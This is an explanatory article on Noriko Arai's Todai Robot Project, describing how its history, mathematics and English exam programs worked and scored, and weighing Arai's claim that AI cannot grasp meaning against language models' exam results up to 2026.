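# Noriko Arai's Todai Robot Project and the claim that AI does not grasp meaning

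## The project, the exam and the book's two claims

The Todai Robot Project was a Japanese research programme to build software that could pass the entrance exam of the University of Tokyo, or Todai, the hardest university in Japan to get into. The National Institute of Informatics (NII) in Tokyo started the project in 2011 under the mathematician Noriko Arai. In November 2016 the team stopped pursuing admission. Arai drew two conclusions from the work in the 2018 bestseller *Artificial Intelligence vs. Children Who Can't Read Textbooks*. The first is that AI works by calculation and statistics and does not grasp what words mean. The second is that many Japanese schoolchildren cannot properly read their own textbooks, which Arai regards as the greater danger. Language models, which are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word, have since passed the exam, and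 in 2026 one of them outscored every human applicant. That result is relevant only to the first claim.

### A question about office work

Arai studied law at Hitotsubashi University and mathematics at the University of Illinois, and took a doctorate at the Tokyo Institute of Technology. Her field is mathematical logic, which studies mathematics itself, its proofs and the formal languages for writing them down. Arai traced the computer back to this field in a lecture that Fujitsu, a computer maker and one of the project's partners, later published. Paradoxes in mathematics had led logicians to write it in a form that a machine could follow, and the modern computer descends from the imaginary machine that Alan Turing then devised.

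The project grew out of a worry about jobs. Early in 2010 Arai was writing a book called *Computers Take Our Jobs* and was unsure of her forecast for the labour market ten years ahead. Arai (2012) recalled in *東大の新入生がコンピュータ？*, a magazine column, that she kept inviting younger researchers to meals and asking how much of the desk work of ordinary salaried employees, leaving aside the highly paid few, robots could take over. Some thought white-collar workers would be gone in twenty years, while others expected little change. Arai thought they disagreed because nobody yet knew which tasks are easy for a computer and which are hard.

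Japan was poorly placed to judge what AI could do, and Arai and Ozaki (2017) blame the Fifth Generation project, a state-backed attempt in the 1980s and early 1990s to build computers that could draw logical inferences of any kind. In *デジタライゼーション時代に求められる人材育成*, a policy paper on what people should learn for a digital economy, they write that the project's failure was a "trauma" and left the country without a single large AI project. Companies and universities did not know how much data a machine needs before its judgments become reliable, and Google's self-driving car and the quiz-show victory of IBM's Watson system threw them into confusion. There was also no shared, concrete picture of which white-collar work AI would take and which it would leave. University entrance exams offered a way to get one, because about half a million final-year pupils sit them each year, most of them presumably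 hoping for white-collar careers. A machine's marks on the same papers would show where it stood among future office workers.

Arai also gave a more technical reason at a round table that Sakurai (2013) wrote up in *人工頭脳プロジェクト「ロボットは東大に入れるか。」*. The accuracy of a learning system rises only with the logarithm of the amount of data, so each further gain requires far more data than the last, and Japanese universities could not hope to collect that much. Twenty years of past exam papers is a very small body of text. Arai conceded that research on reasoning accurately from so little would run against the worldwide trend, and she called the project a hedge against risk for that reason.

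### Two stages and two dates

Applicants to Todai sit two exams. At the time of the project, the first was the Center Test, a national multiple-choice test that Japan used until 2020 and then replaced with the Common Test. The second is the university's own exam, in which candidates write out their answers. The project worked mostly with mock papers from commercial test providers. The 2016 mock of the Center Test was worth 950 points across Japanese, mathematics, English, physics and two history papers. The mocks of the university's exam included six mathematics problems for science applicants and a world history essay of up to 540 characters.

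"Todai Robot" (Torobo-kun in Japanese) was a collective name for the exam programs, not a physical robot. NII explained in its press release on the 2016 results, *センター試験模試 6 科目で偏差値 50 以上* (2016), that universities and companies entered teams for the subjects that suited their research, and the best result in each subject counted as Todai Robot's mark.

In NII Today's *Can a Robot Get Into the University of Tokyo?* (2013), Yusuke Miyao, a language-processing researcher who helped direct the project, explained why it chose an exam when computers could already beat professionals at chess and shogi (Japanese chess). His reason was that exam questions lack the sharply defined rules of a board game, so answering them requires something closer to human handling of information. The exam still depends less on common sense than a primary-school test does. Miyao gave the example of a factory that builds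 3 cars a day and asked how long it would take to build 12. A child immediately sees what to calculate, but a program with no concept of a car or a factory cannot work out how the two relate. It therefore cannot set up the division, though it could easily compute integrals.

The "benchmark targets" NII announced in the same issue were a high score on the Center Test by 2016 and a pass in the Todai entrance exam in 2021. Fujitsu gave the dates as fiscal years, which in Japan end in March, so some press reports give the later deadline as March 2022. NII seems never to have specified a number for "high score".

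The marks themselves usually come as deviation scores, a scale familiar to every Japanese pupil:

deviation score = 50 + 10 × (score − mean) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely candidates' marks spread around the mean. A candidate with an average mark gets a deviation score of 50, and a candidate one standard deviation above average gets 60. In the 2016 mock of the Center Test, Todai Robot scored 77 points in world history against a mean of 44.8, which gave it a deviation score of 66.3. These figures imply a standard deviation of just under 20 points.

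The scale ranks candidates against everyone else who sat the same paper, so 57 among all university hopefuls is a far weaker result than 57 among Todai applicants. Todai Robot's overall deviation score in 2016 was 57.1, which puts it above roughly 76 per cent of candidates if marks follow a bell curve. This is closer to Arai and Ozaki's "top 25 per cent" than to the 80 per cent in Business Insider's *A robot did better than 80% of students* (2017), a report on Arai's TED talk.

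### What stopped in November 2016

On 14 November 2016, Arai told a press conference that extending existing technology would never get AI into Todai. Chugai Igakusha's *人工知能が東大に合格する日は来るか*, a book chapter that reports the remark, treats the press conference as the end of the ten-year project after five years. The Japan Times reported that the team had "failed" and was "abandoning the effort", and noted that overall results had hardly moved in a year and still fell short of what Todai requires. NII's release of that day does not mention giving up admission. It lists a high Center Test score as "one of the goals" and describes the project's purpose as providing an objective benchmark of AI's progress, useful to anyone asking where AI might replace people.

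Arai described the aim differently from the newspaper. In *Driving the Robotics Age* (2016), an article in the government magazine Highlighting Japan, she said that "the real aim" was to show society accurately what AI can and cannot do, and how much white-collar work it could take on. The article dates from February 2016, nine months before the team stopped, when 2021 was still the official target, so she did not come up with this explanation afterwards to save face.

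Earlier documents also support her. In her 2012 column, Arai wrote that she did not know whether a robot would get into Todai, but that the attempt would show either way which supposedly intellectual activities a machine can imitate. At the 2013 round table, she proposed that about once every thirty years researchers reunite the scattered branches of AI, push as far as the technology of the time allows, work out what can and cannot be done, and leave the rest for the next generation.

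Admission was still a real target. At that round table, Arai also said it was important to believe it could be done, and took it as a good sign that so many researchers did. Takuya Matsuzaki, who worked on the mathematics programs, told NII Today in 2013 that he expected to reach the passing line by starting with questions that are easy for computers and gradually widening the range. NII (2014) repeated both dates in a press release. In a project poster from about the same time, *ロボットは東大に入れるか*, Arai, Aizawa and colleagues both ask whether machine intelligence has limits and announce that the team is working towards admission in fiscal 2021.

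So the team did give up a public target five years early, as the newspaper reported, though Arai was right that mapping the limits of AI had been part of the plan from the start. Stopping early limits what the project can prove. Five years of mock exams showed how far a particular set of methods had progressed by 2016. The claim that no extension of those methods would ever pass was a forecast, and the team stopped before testing it.

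Some work continued. The Japan Times reported that the researchers would turn to the skills that written answers require, and the telecommunications company NTT kept developing its English program under the project's name. By the time NII announced that program's latest result in *2019 年大学入試センター試験英語筆記科目において AI が 185 点を獲得！* (2019), the project's official description no longer included either target date. The stated aim was now to find out how far AI can solve problems that people solve.

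### Four statements in one book

The book came out in February 2018 and sold more than 300,000 copies in Japan. It won the Japan Essayists Club Award and the 2019 Business Book Award, and its publisher sold translation rights for Chinese, Korean and Thai. Arai begins with the exam project and the jobs that AI threatens, then argues that AI's limits are permanent enough to rule out a "singularity", the moment when AI overtakes human intelligence. In the third chapter she discusses a reading survey of 25,000 people. In the last she predicts an economic depression in which companies cannot find people for the work that AI leaves over, and the people AI has displaced cannot do it.

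That argument has at least four parts, and each needs different evidence.

1. *The exam programs did not grasp meaning.* Arai and Ozaki write that Todai Robot solved problems only on the surface. This is a claim about particular pieces of software, and one can settle most of it by looking at how they worked.
2. *AI of the near future will not grasp meaning either, so no singularity is coming.* Arai's own short version is in *子どもたちの読解力向上に向け、組織的な対策を*, a message to schools: present and near-future AI cannot understand meaning and can give only statistical answers from big data, which leaves it helpless before problems of a kind it has not seen. In the book she uses the headings "AI Cannot Understand Meaning" and "The Singularity Will Never Come".
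3. *Many pupils also read without grasping meaning.* The heading here is "One in Three Cannot Read a Simple Text". The evidence comes from the Reading Skill Test (RST), in which people answer questions about short passages from textbooks, newspapers and similar sources.
4. *Those pupils are the ones whose work AI will take.* Arai and Ozaki expect people without the skills that machines lack to be left clinging to low-paid work. In the book the corresponding heading is "White-Collar Workers Divided by AI".

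All four depend heavily on the word "meaning". Arai uses it for the connection between language and the things and situations it describes, and in the message to schools she says the biggest difference between people and AI is whether the object feels real to them. The opposite is surface reading, or answering from keywords and word patterns without working out what the sentence means. Arai and Ozaki compare a call centre with an odd-job service, which look alike to us because both listen to a customer and fix a problem. A program can handle many of the calls by ranking stored answers by how closely their wording resembles the question, whereas the odd-job worker has to understand the situation in the customer's house.

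The claim about future AI is absolute in the heading, which uses the word "never", but Arai and Ozaki's reasoning for it is conditional. They argue that present theory offers no mathematics of meaning, and that a machine that understands is impossible until mathematicians find one. Such a discovery would end the limit without proving Arai wrong about the technology of 2016, but a machine that grasped meaning without it would count against her.

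Passing an exam does not automatically show that a machine grasps meaning. Arai and Ozaki report that Todai Robot kept up with human candidates on a 600-character history essay by searching textbooks and Wikipedia and pasting passages together. They conclude that what matters is whether an exam contains questions that nobody can solve without understanding them. The forecast that AI would not get into Todai therefore assumes both that machines will not grasp meaning and that Todai's questions require it. If a machine passes, at least one of these assumptions is false, but the pass alone does not show which. Tetsunari Inamura, the project's robotics specialist, had already separated the two assumptions in 2013. He described a primary-school problem in which butter holds beans to a metal rod, a candle heats one end, and pupils must say in what order the beans fall. Inamura thought that even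 a program that passed the Todai exam would be unable to answer, because nobody could turn the problem into symbols or an equation.

Arai linked her claim about pupils to the exam project. She reasoned that if software that understood nothing could beat three-quarters of the candidates, perhaps many of the candidates did not understand much either. That was a good reason to test their reading, but the exam result is weak evidence for the claim, because a program with a vast memory and a pupil with an ordinary one can get the same mark in quite different ways. The claim therefore depends on the reading tests alone.

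The claim about jobs is more vulnerable because it depends both on pupils reading poorly and on machines staying bad at work that requires understanding. If machines became good at that work too, weak readers would still be in trouble, but strong readers would lose the protection that Arai promises them.

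## How the exam systems worked and what they scored

Todai Robot was a collection of programs that worked in very different ways. The history program searched books, the mathematics program did algebra, and the English program calculated which sequence of words was most probable. A high mark in one subject therefore doesn't show how well Todai Robot could do in another. The programs also had human help. Arai and Matsuzaki explain in *The impact of A.I. on education* (2014) that people had annotated the files for the 2013 mock exam to mark the structure of each document.

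### World history

Arai and Matsuzaki class more than three-quarters of the Center Test's social studies questions as true/false questions. These are harder for a search program than quiz questions are, because a textbook rarely states the fact in the same words as the question. Suppose a textbook records that Yasunari Kawabata won the Nobel Prize in Literature for the novel *Snow Country*. It follows that Kawabata wrote *Snow Country*, but a program that only counts shared words would just as readily accept that he criticised it. Researchers call the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another "textual entailment". In an international evaluation built on Center Test history questions, the best system got 57 per cent right, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options.

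The IT company Nihon Unisys developed the program that scored 76 points in 2015 and 77 in 2016. *日本ユニシスがセンター試験模試「世界史Ｂ」で好成績* (2015), by Nihon Unisys and NII, describes the 2015 version. The program first searched textbooks, Wikipedia and a database of historical events for passages related to the question. It then evaluated each option with three methods and combined the results.

The task in one practice question was to find the false statement among four about India's Gupta dynasty. The first statement was that the dynasty made Purushapura its capital. One method hid "Purushapura", searched for the word that fit the gap, and found Pataliputra. Another compared the grammatical structure of the statement and the closest textbook sentence, which had Pataliputra in the same position. The last checked how often the terms appear near one another, a trick the designers took from pupils who memorise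 which person goes with which event. It found that Purushapura did not appear near the dynasty's dates, 320 to 550.

Each method divided ten points among the four options and gave the fewest to the one most likely to be false. Purushapura received one point from each method, for a total of three, while the other options received nine each. The program correctly chose Purushapura. None of these steps used information about what a capital or a dynasty is. Nihon Unisys thought the approach had limits, and that going further would take common sense and a better command of Japanese.

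Other teams built the essay program for Todai's own history paper. The cut-and-paste method that Arai and Ozaki describe was close to that of most automatic summarisers of the time, which picked out important sentences by surface clues and rearranged them with small changes. Todai Robot kept up with human candidates on the 600-character essay in 2015, when it earned 9 points out of 26 against a mean of 4.3. Its 2016 essay earned 3 out of 20 against a mean of 4.6.

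### Mathematics

Word matching does not work in mathematics, where one misread word changes the equation. *The Most Uncreative Examinee* (Matsuzaki, Iwane and colleagues, 2014) describes a program that translated the whole question into logic instead. Its dictionary gave each word a grammatical category and a small piece of a formula. A parser combined these pieces into a formula for each sentence, and then into one for the whole question. The program then replaced terms such as "distance" with their definitions until, if all went well, only polynomial equations and inequalities remained, which an algebra program solved.

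A question from Hokkaido University's 2011 exam shows the steps. Matsuzaki, Yokono and colleagues use it as an illustration in *代ゼミセンター模試タスクにおけるエラーの分析*, the project teams' analysis of their own errors. As *t* runs through the real numbers, the points (t + 2, t + 2, t) form a line *l*. A sphere *S* with centre (a, b, c) passes through (0, 0, 0), (2, 1, 0) and (1, 2, 0), and has a point in common with *l*. Candidates must find the condition on a, b and c. Slightly simplified, the translation is:

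there exist *l*, *S* and *R* such that *l* is the set of points (t + 2, t + 2, t), *S* = sphere((a, b, c), R), (0, 0, 0) ∈ S, (2, 1, 0) ∈ S, (1, 2, 0) ∈ S, and S ∩ l ≠ ∅

The rest is algebra, which one can follow by hand. The three given points are equally far from the centre, so 4a + 2b = 5 and 2a + 4b = 5, which makes a and b both 5/6. The sphere meets the line if there is a real number *t* such that

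3t² + (14/3 − 2c)t + 4/3 = 0

Such a *t* exists exactly when (14/3 − 2c)² ≥ 16, so c must be at most 1/3 or at least 13/3.

The program did this last step by quantifier elimination, a procedure that turns a statement containing "there is a *t* such that" into an equivalent one without it. *Using Machine Learning to Improve Cylindrical Algebraic Decomposition* (2018) gives a simpler example, in which "there is an *x* such that x² + bx + c = 0" becomes b² − 4c ≥ 0. The procedure always works for polynomials over the real numbers, but its running time can grow doubly exponentially with the number of variables. Translating word by word made this worse by producing far more complicated formulas than a person would write. On one mock question, the algebra program would have had to divide a seven-dimensional space into more than 10⁵¹ cells.

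Arai and Ozaki describe Todai Robot as solving problems only on the surface. That description therefore fits the history system better than the mathematics system. Matsuzaki, Iwane and colleagues regard a formula that captures when a sentence is true as one of the best available approximations of its meaning, and their program produced such formulas. But its dictionary connected "sphere" only to other mathematical expressions, which is enough for geometry but would not help with Miyao's question about the car factory.

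### English

For fill-in-the-gap questions, the English program tried each of the four options and used a language model trained on 1.9 billion sentences to calculate which version was most probable. *英語問題への挑戦から分かった技術的課題* (Higashinaka, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2017) reports that this method got 85.7 per cent on such questions, which came mostly from past papers. A similar method got 96.2 per cent on questions that ask candidates to put words in order.

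An earlier version of the program did not tend to miss the same questions as pupils. In the teams' error analysis of 60 gap questions from mock papers, the program got 47 right, and the pupils' most popular answer was right on 48. Both were right on 37, close to the 37.6 expected if the program's errors were unrelated to the pupils'.

Results were much worse on questions that went beyond a sentence or two. The 2016 program got 45 per cent on completing conversations and 40 per cent on identifying a speaker's main point, again with four options per question. On questions about a long passage, it had got 9 out of 15 right from past papers, but it got all five wrong in the 2016 mock, which paraphrased heavily and required common-sense judgments. The neural networks of the time helped little. Higashinaka and colleagues blamed a shortage of training data and too little work on how to handle meaning.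 The team's written English mark was 95 out of 200 in both 2014 and 2016, but it rose to 185 in 2019 with models trained in advance on very large amounts of text.

### The Center Test mock of June 2016

NII published these marks for the 2016 mock, along with the previous year's deviation scores:

| Paper (maximum) | Todai Robot | Mean | Deviation score, 2016 | Deviation score, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
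| Japanese (200) | 96 | 96.8 | 49.7 | 45.1 |
| Mathematics IA (100) | 70 | 54.4 | 57.8 | 64.0 |
| Mathematics IIB (100) | 59 | 46.5 | 55.5 | 65.8 |
| English, written (200) | 95 | 92.9 | 50.5 | 48.4 |
| English, listening (50) | 14 | 26.3 | 36.2 | 40.5 |
| Physics (100) | 62 | 45.8 | 59.0 | 46.5 |
| Japanese history (100) | 52 | 47.3 | 52.9 | 54.8 |
| World history (100) | 77 | 44.8 | 66.3 | 66.5 |
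| Total (950) | 525 | 437.8 | 57.1 | 57.8 |

The overall deviation score of 57.1 is 0.71 standard deviations above the mean, or roughly the top 24 per cent. Many reports, including the Nippon.com article *The Limits of AI*, say "top 20%", which would have required a deviation score of about 58.4, or some 16 more points on the test. That exaggeration is small compared with the gap between Todai Robot's 55 per cent on the national test and the roughly 80 per cent that Todai applicants need to reach the second stage.

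People also helped the program earn some of the 525 points. In mathematics, they added missing dictionary entries and corrected some of the program's interpretations of how sentences were related. Without those corrections, it would have scored 43 on each mathematics paper and 482 overall, a deviation score of about 53.6. In physics, people rewrote the questions in a formal language. The program then simulated the situation or used a special solver, and people set up part of the simulations too, according to NII, Cybernet Systems and Fujitsu Laboratories' *数学（東大２次模試）76.2、物理（入試センター試験模試）59.0 数学と物理の偏差値を大幅に向上！* (2016). Subtracting the physics marks as well leaves 420, which is below the mean, though guessing would have recovered some of those marks.

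### The "80 per cent chance of admission"

A forecast based on the mock exam, which the education company Benesse provided, gave Todai Robot at least an 80 per cent chance of getting into 535 of Japan's 756 universities. Todai Robot did not sit those universities' own exams.

A university counted towards the 535 if even one of its admission routes had the 80 per cent rating. The result was more modest by department, with 3,046 out of 6,405 having that rating, and only 53 out of 2,096 at national and other public universities. Private universities made up 512 of the 535. Private universities' ratings used only the subjects and weightings of each admission route, so English listening, Todai Robot's worst paper, did not affect the rating for a route that left it out. The number of universities had risen from 474 the year before, although the overall deviation score had slipped and the number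 of public universities had fallen from 33 to 23.

### The written Todai mocks

Todai Robot got its best result on the exam that was expected to be harder, the 2016 mock of Todai's mathematics paper for science applicants. It solved four of the six problems completely and without human help, and scored 80 out of 120 against a mean of 30.8. Its deviation score was 76.2, which is 2.62 standard deviations above the mean of people preparing for Todai.

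The program and the human candidates did badly on different problems. The program left the probability problem blank, though candidates averaged 9.9 out of 20 on it, and solved a problem about the volume of a solid on which they averaged only 2.4. Matsuzaki, Iwane and colleagues had already set probability questions aside in their 2014 paper because their formal language could not express them.

Nagoya University and NII's *東大２次模試の数学で偏差値 76.2を記録！* (2016) attributes the improvement to a larger dictionary, better parsing and the automation of steps previously done by hand. The program could also now turn some trigonometry questions into polynomials. These were real advances, but the deviation scores for the science paper varied widely from year to year, at 61.2 in 2013, 55.7 in 2014, 44.3 in 2015 and 76.2 in 2016. Much depended on which topics came up, since each paper had only six problems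 and the test provider was different in 2015.

The other written results were lower. Todai Robot scored 68.1 on the mathematics paper for humanities applicants, with human help on two of the four problems. In world history it scored 16 out of 60 against a mean of 14.5, a deviation score of 51.8. It beat the mean mainly because it did well on questions with one-word answers, which made up for its poor essay.

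### Why the programs got questions wrong

The Japanese history program failed on a question in the 2014 mock for a reason similar to the one Miyao illustrated with his car factory. Candidates had to judge whether it was true that wet-rice farming did not reach Hokkaido, where people continued to live by gathering, hunting and fishing. The program looked for the answer in a school history glossary. According to the glossary, a later culture in Hokkaido did some farming but lived mainly by hunting and fishing. Someone who knows that growing rice in paddies is a kind of farming, and that hunting is another way of getting food, can work out from this that the statement is sound. The program only scored how well keywords from the question matched the glossary, and this entry does not mention wet rice.

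Arai has this kind of failure in mind, but many others were more mundane. One false statement in the same paper gave the wrong hereditary titles for the clans that ran the early Yamato state. The program did not recognise the titles, each a single character, as keywords, so it deducted nothing when they were missing from the glossary and accepted the statement as true. A better keyword list might have fixed this without improving the program's grasp of meaning.

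In the error analysis, the teams counted every cause that contributed to a wrong answer, because it is hard to trace one to a single cause. Missing general knowledge contributed to 9 of the 18 wrong answers in Japanese history but only 2 of the 13 in world history, where trouble picking out the relevant text or keywords came up eight times. Annotators had earlier classed all 36 Japanese history questions as tests of textbook memory and none as requiring common sense. People evidently use general knowledge without noticing, which makes it hard to tell in advance what an exam question tests.

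In mathematics the main obstacle was often computing time. Matsuzaki, Iwane and colleagues tested their 2014 program on 47 real entrance exam questions that could be expressed in polynomials. People annotated the text first, and the program solved 23. Of the 24 failures, 14 ran past the 15-minute limit after the program had reduced the question to polynomials, and only five came from faulty translation or gaps in the grammar. Both kinds of failure score zero, so readers cannot tell from the scores alone how many marks the programs lost by not grasping meaning.

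The Japanese exam offers better evidence, because the same team tried two kinds of text. For essays, the team's method compared the wording of each option with the passage around the underlined phrase. Satoshi Sato (2021), in *大学入試問題と文章の理解*, recalls that the team reached about 50 per cent on five-option reading questions about essays but made almost no progress on novels. Sato's explanation is that the essay questions ask what the text states, which a program can often find without understanding it, whereas the novel questions ask what the author left unsaid.

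## Arai's argument that AI cannot grasp meaning, and the exam results since 2019

A better program might have handled novels, as later ones handled long English passages. Arai thought that no amount of such progress would lead to understanding. Her reason was mathematical, so it applies to programs written after 2016 as well as to Todai Robot.

### The argument from mathematics

Arai and Ozaki set out the reasoning in their 2017 paper, and Arai's book makes the same case. It has five steps:

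1. Computers do only what mathematics can express. For AI, that means logic, probability and statistics.
2. No mathematics exists for what words mean in the real world.
3. Programs therefore measure how close two strings of words are, because they cannot measure how close their meanings are.
4. Answers found in this way are likely to be right, but nothing guarantees them.
5. A machine that understands has to wait for a new mathematical theory.

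The call-centre program, for example, should pick the stored entry nearest in meaning to what the customer says, but a computer can only calculate a distance that somebody has defined mathematically. Programs usually turn each string of words into a vector, a list of numbers, and learn from past calls which entry fits which vectors. Suppose a bank's customer says "I lost my card". The wording is closer to "I lost my card reader" than to "My purse was stolen", but the stolen purse calls for much the same response as the lost card. With enough past calls, a program will still get this case right. If its first choice is correct 99 per cent of the time, Arai and Ozaki write, it can handle 99 calls out of 100. At 85 per cent it may annoy customers, so companies have it show the best few matches to a member of staff, who chooses one.

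In slides for a later talk on reading, Arai used a quiz clue that asks which planet shares its name with Mozart's last symphony. A program can reduce the clue to "Mozart", "last" and "symphony" and look up the answer. Arai concludes that AI cannot understand meaning or guarantee correctness, but that it often "hits" with big data and deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks).

Logic is an exception to the claim about guarantees, because a valid proof from true premises never leads to a false conclusion. But a program that reasons by logic needs a great deal of knowledge written down first. Arai and Ozaki give the example of reading that Europe lies further north than Japan and so has longer summer days. People conclude that Europe's summer nights are shorter, because they know that day and night together make up 24 hours. A program without that piece of common sense cannot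 draw the conclusion. The Fifth Generation project failed for this reason, although its approach worked in narrow fields.

Arai and Ozaki also expected the objection that nobody can know the future. They replied that if a machine that understands ever appears, it will come from a discovery in mathematics, not from a revolution in AI or hardware. In their view, a machine that understood without the mathematical theory behind it would be a miracle from science fiction.

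In the message to schools, Arai predicted that AI would not pass the entrance exams of the hardest national universities and would be unable to handle problems it had not seen before. Both predictions follow from her argument. She limited them to present and near-future AI but gave no date.

### English in 2019

The first result to challenge the argument came from the project's own English team. The National Institute of Informatics' *AI achieved a score of 185 on the English written exam* (2019) reports that NTT and its partners scored 185 out of 200 on that year's Center Test, a deviation score of 64.1. They built on XLNet, a neural network that first learns from a huge amount of ordinary text and then needs only a fairly small set of exam questions to adapt to the task. Arai and Ozaki had written two years earlier that deep learning cannot generalise from a few examples as people do. XLNet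 made the shortage of exam questions much less of an obstacle, but it doesn't refute their claim, because it learns from far more text than any person reads before sitting an exam.

XLNet on its own would have scored 154, a deviation score of 57.0. Todai Robot's deviation score on the 2016 mock was 50.5, so XLNet accounts for about half of the rise and the team's own methods for the rest. One method was for questions that ask which sentence doesn't belong in a paragraph. XLNet got only 6 out of 15 right, because few such questions existed for it to learn from. The team generated large numbers of practice questions by changing the order of sentences in normal text, and the improved program got all 15 right. For pronunciation questions, the team used dictionaries.

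Nobody had discovered a mathematics of meaning in the meantime. Arai could fairly answer that there was still no machine that understands meaning, and the team listed leaflets, graphs and conversations as unsolved because they require common sense and knowledge other than language. But the result shows that a program could get much further without such a mathematics than Todai Robot's results had suggested.

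### From failure to first place

The later trials used general-purpose language models not built for exams. LifePrompt, a Tokyo AI company, ran the best-known series, and LifePrompt (2025) lists attempts at Todai's exam in March 2024 and March 2025. Kyodo News' *In Japan, ChatGPT tops 2 universities’ entrance exams* (2026) reports the third attempt. Kyodo News' *ChatGPT earns perfect scores in 9 entrance exam subjects* (2026) gives the marks on the Common Test.

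| Year | Common Test, subjects typical for a Todai humanities applicant | Todai entrance exam |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 66% | GPT-4 failed |
| 2025 | 91% | o1 passed, according to Kyodo News |
| 2026 | 97% | GPT-5.2 Thinking beat the best human applicants |

In 2026 LifePrompt gave the questions to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Thinking as images, and teachers from the cram school Kawai Juku marked the written answers. With the Common Test included, the model scored 503 out of 550 on the Todai science exam, and the best human applicant scored 453. On the humanities exam the model scored 452 and the best applicant 434. It also beat the top applicants to Kyoto University's law and medical faculties. Asia Business Daily's *AI Models Take University of Tokyo Exam... Surpass Top Human Scores* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 496 on the same science exam, which was also higher than the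 best applicant's score.

Accounts of the 2025 results differ. Asia News Network's *ChatGPT ‘passes’ U. of Tokyo’s entrance exam with top score* (2026) quotes a LifePrompt official as saying that ChatGPT was not even within range of passing "last year". The official also said that reaching the top score had taken two years, which fits the 2024 failure better. Either way, Arai's forecast held for some time, since the project had aimed to pass in 2021 and GPT-4 still failed in LifePrompt's trial of March 2024.

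ChatGPT's marks rose fastest in mathematics. It got all 120 points on the 2026 science-track mathematics paper, compared with 38 the year before. Todai Robot had scored 80 on a mock of that paper in 2016. The papers differ, so the comparison is rough, but Todai Robot, which translated questions into logic, may well have remained better at mathematics than language models for most of the following decade.

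GPT-5.2 could not have memorised the 2026 questions during training. OpenAI's *運用 GPT‑5.2 推動科學與數學進步* (2025), a page on the model's use in science, is dated 11 December 2025, and applicants sat Todai's exam on 25 and 26 February 2026. A model could still find published answers online. LifePrompt blocked search sites in its Common Test trial. Nagase, which runs the Toshin cram schools, tested three models on Todai's papers as soon as the exam ended, before answers could spread. According to Nagase's *2026年東大二次試験、最新ＡＩが理三合格レベルを突破、９割に迫る。* (2026), GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 each scored more than 80 per cent on both the science and the humanities papers. Applicants usually need about 60 per cent overall to pass. Nagase's own staff marked the answers, but the scores are so far above the pass line that somewhat stricter marking would not change the outcome.

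The models were weak in history in both trials. In LifePrompt's trial, ChatGPT scored 90 per cent in English but only 25 per cent on essay questions in subjects such as world history. According to Nagase, Todai's Japanese history exam gives candidates historical documents and expects them to explain the period in a historian's terms, but the models tended merely to summarise the documents. This resembles the surface reading that Arai had in mind, though summarising a document in new words goes beyond what Todai Robot's essay program did. The models also struggled with diagrams. Claude worked out the equations for a region it had to draw on a plane, but could not draw it.

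### Problems nobody had solved

Todai's exam is only a mild test of Arai's other prediction, because its questions are new each year but resemble earlier ones. Problems that nobody has solved yet are a stronger test. The AI researcher Shota Imai, who trained at Todai, gives examples in *生成AIで世界はこう変わる* (2025), a lecture on generative AI. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, which combines language models with evolutionary computation, a method that repeatedly varies candidate solutions and keeps the best. AlphaEvolve produced a new algorithm for calculating with matrices (tables of numbers) and new results on open mathematical problems.

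AlphaEvolve had help from people, who chose the problems and supplied a program that scored each attempt, and its language models had presumably learned from many published algorithms. But the new answers did not exist anywhere for the models to imitate. A system that cannot handle anything it has not seen could not have produced them, so this prediction was wrong.

Automatic checking also complicates the claim that AI's answers are only ever probably correct. A language model chooses its next step statistically, but for some mathematical problems another program can check the finished answer exactly, so the result can be as certain as any in mathematics. This is consistent in principle with Arai's argument, which includes logic among the things computers can do. Nobody has such a checker for a history essay, or for the odd-job worker's judgment of what is wrong in a customer's house. AlphaEvolve's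 mathematical results are also little evidence of whether AI grasps meaning in Arai's sense, because matrices are not things in the world that words have to connect to.

### "Plausible" and "true"

By September 2024 Arai had changed her assessment of what AI could pass. In *生成AIの教育に及ぼす影響について*, a set of slides for the education ministry, she wrote that generative AI was presumably within range of admission to hard universities. She listed this among the problems AI creates for schools, because a candidate who gets answers from a chatbot is harder to catch than one who asks a person. How much she conceded is unclear, because "hard universities" is a looser phrase than the "hardest national universities" of her earlier forecast, and she mentions on the slide that Todai Robot had already reached the 80 per cent rating at some departments of well-known private universities in 2016.

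Arai now focused mainly on hallucination, in which a model presents false statements as facts. She argued that because a language model predicts the next word, its designers have optimised it for plausible text, and true statements are a by-product. She saw no fundamental solution and did not expect stronger logical reasoning to provide one. She showed the ministry ChatGPT's answer to a history question from Todai's 2022 exam. A marker had given the answer zero, and every century in it was wrong. ChatGPT wrote that Babur conquered Turkestan in the 13th century, but he lived in the 16th century and conquered northern India. According to Arai, only a careful reader with fact-checking skills and expertise in the subject would normally notice such errors, so most pupils would miss them.

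This argument was not new, since "cannot guarantee correctness" had already appeared next to "cannot understand meaning" in the earlier slides. The two claims are different, though. An error rate is a measure of how far to trust a system, and people who get a date wrong may still know what a conquest is. An answer with every century wrong is stronger evidence against understanding, because it suggests that the model had no grasp of the order of events. The score of 25 per cent for history essays in 2026 suggests that this weakness remained, although Kyodo News does not say how many marks were lost because of false statements.

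Arai's description of training has also become less accurate. Shota Imai explains that since o1, which came out in the same month as Arai's slides, developers have used large-scale reinforcement learning to make models reason for longer before they answer. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good results, which in mathematics or programming can mean correct ones. A model trained this way is no longer optimised for plausibility alone, even if it still hallucinates. Arai herself thought that reinforcement learning probably explained why ChatGPT responds so flexibly.

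### Can a machine learn what nobody can define?

The argument from mathematics is weakest where it moves from "no theory of meaning exists" to "no machine can grasp meaning". This step assumes that engineers can build only what they can first specify. That was largely true of Todai Robot's mathematics program, since people had to write its dictionary. It is much less true of a neural network, where training adjusts billions of numbers to improve the output without anyone deciding what each number should stand for.

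In *AIを受容した先に見える未来* (2025), an interview on the history and future of AI, Sadao Kurohashi, the director of Arai's institute, says that the calculations inside a language model are plain, but nobody clearly knows why models became so capable so suddenly. Shota Imai goes further and suggests that difficult theory may not matter much. He points to scaling laws, which describe how performance improves steadily as developers increase data, computation and model size.

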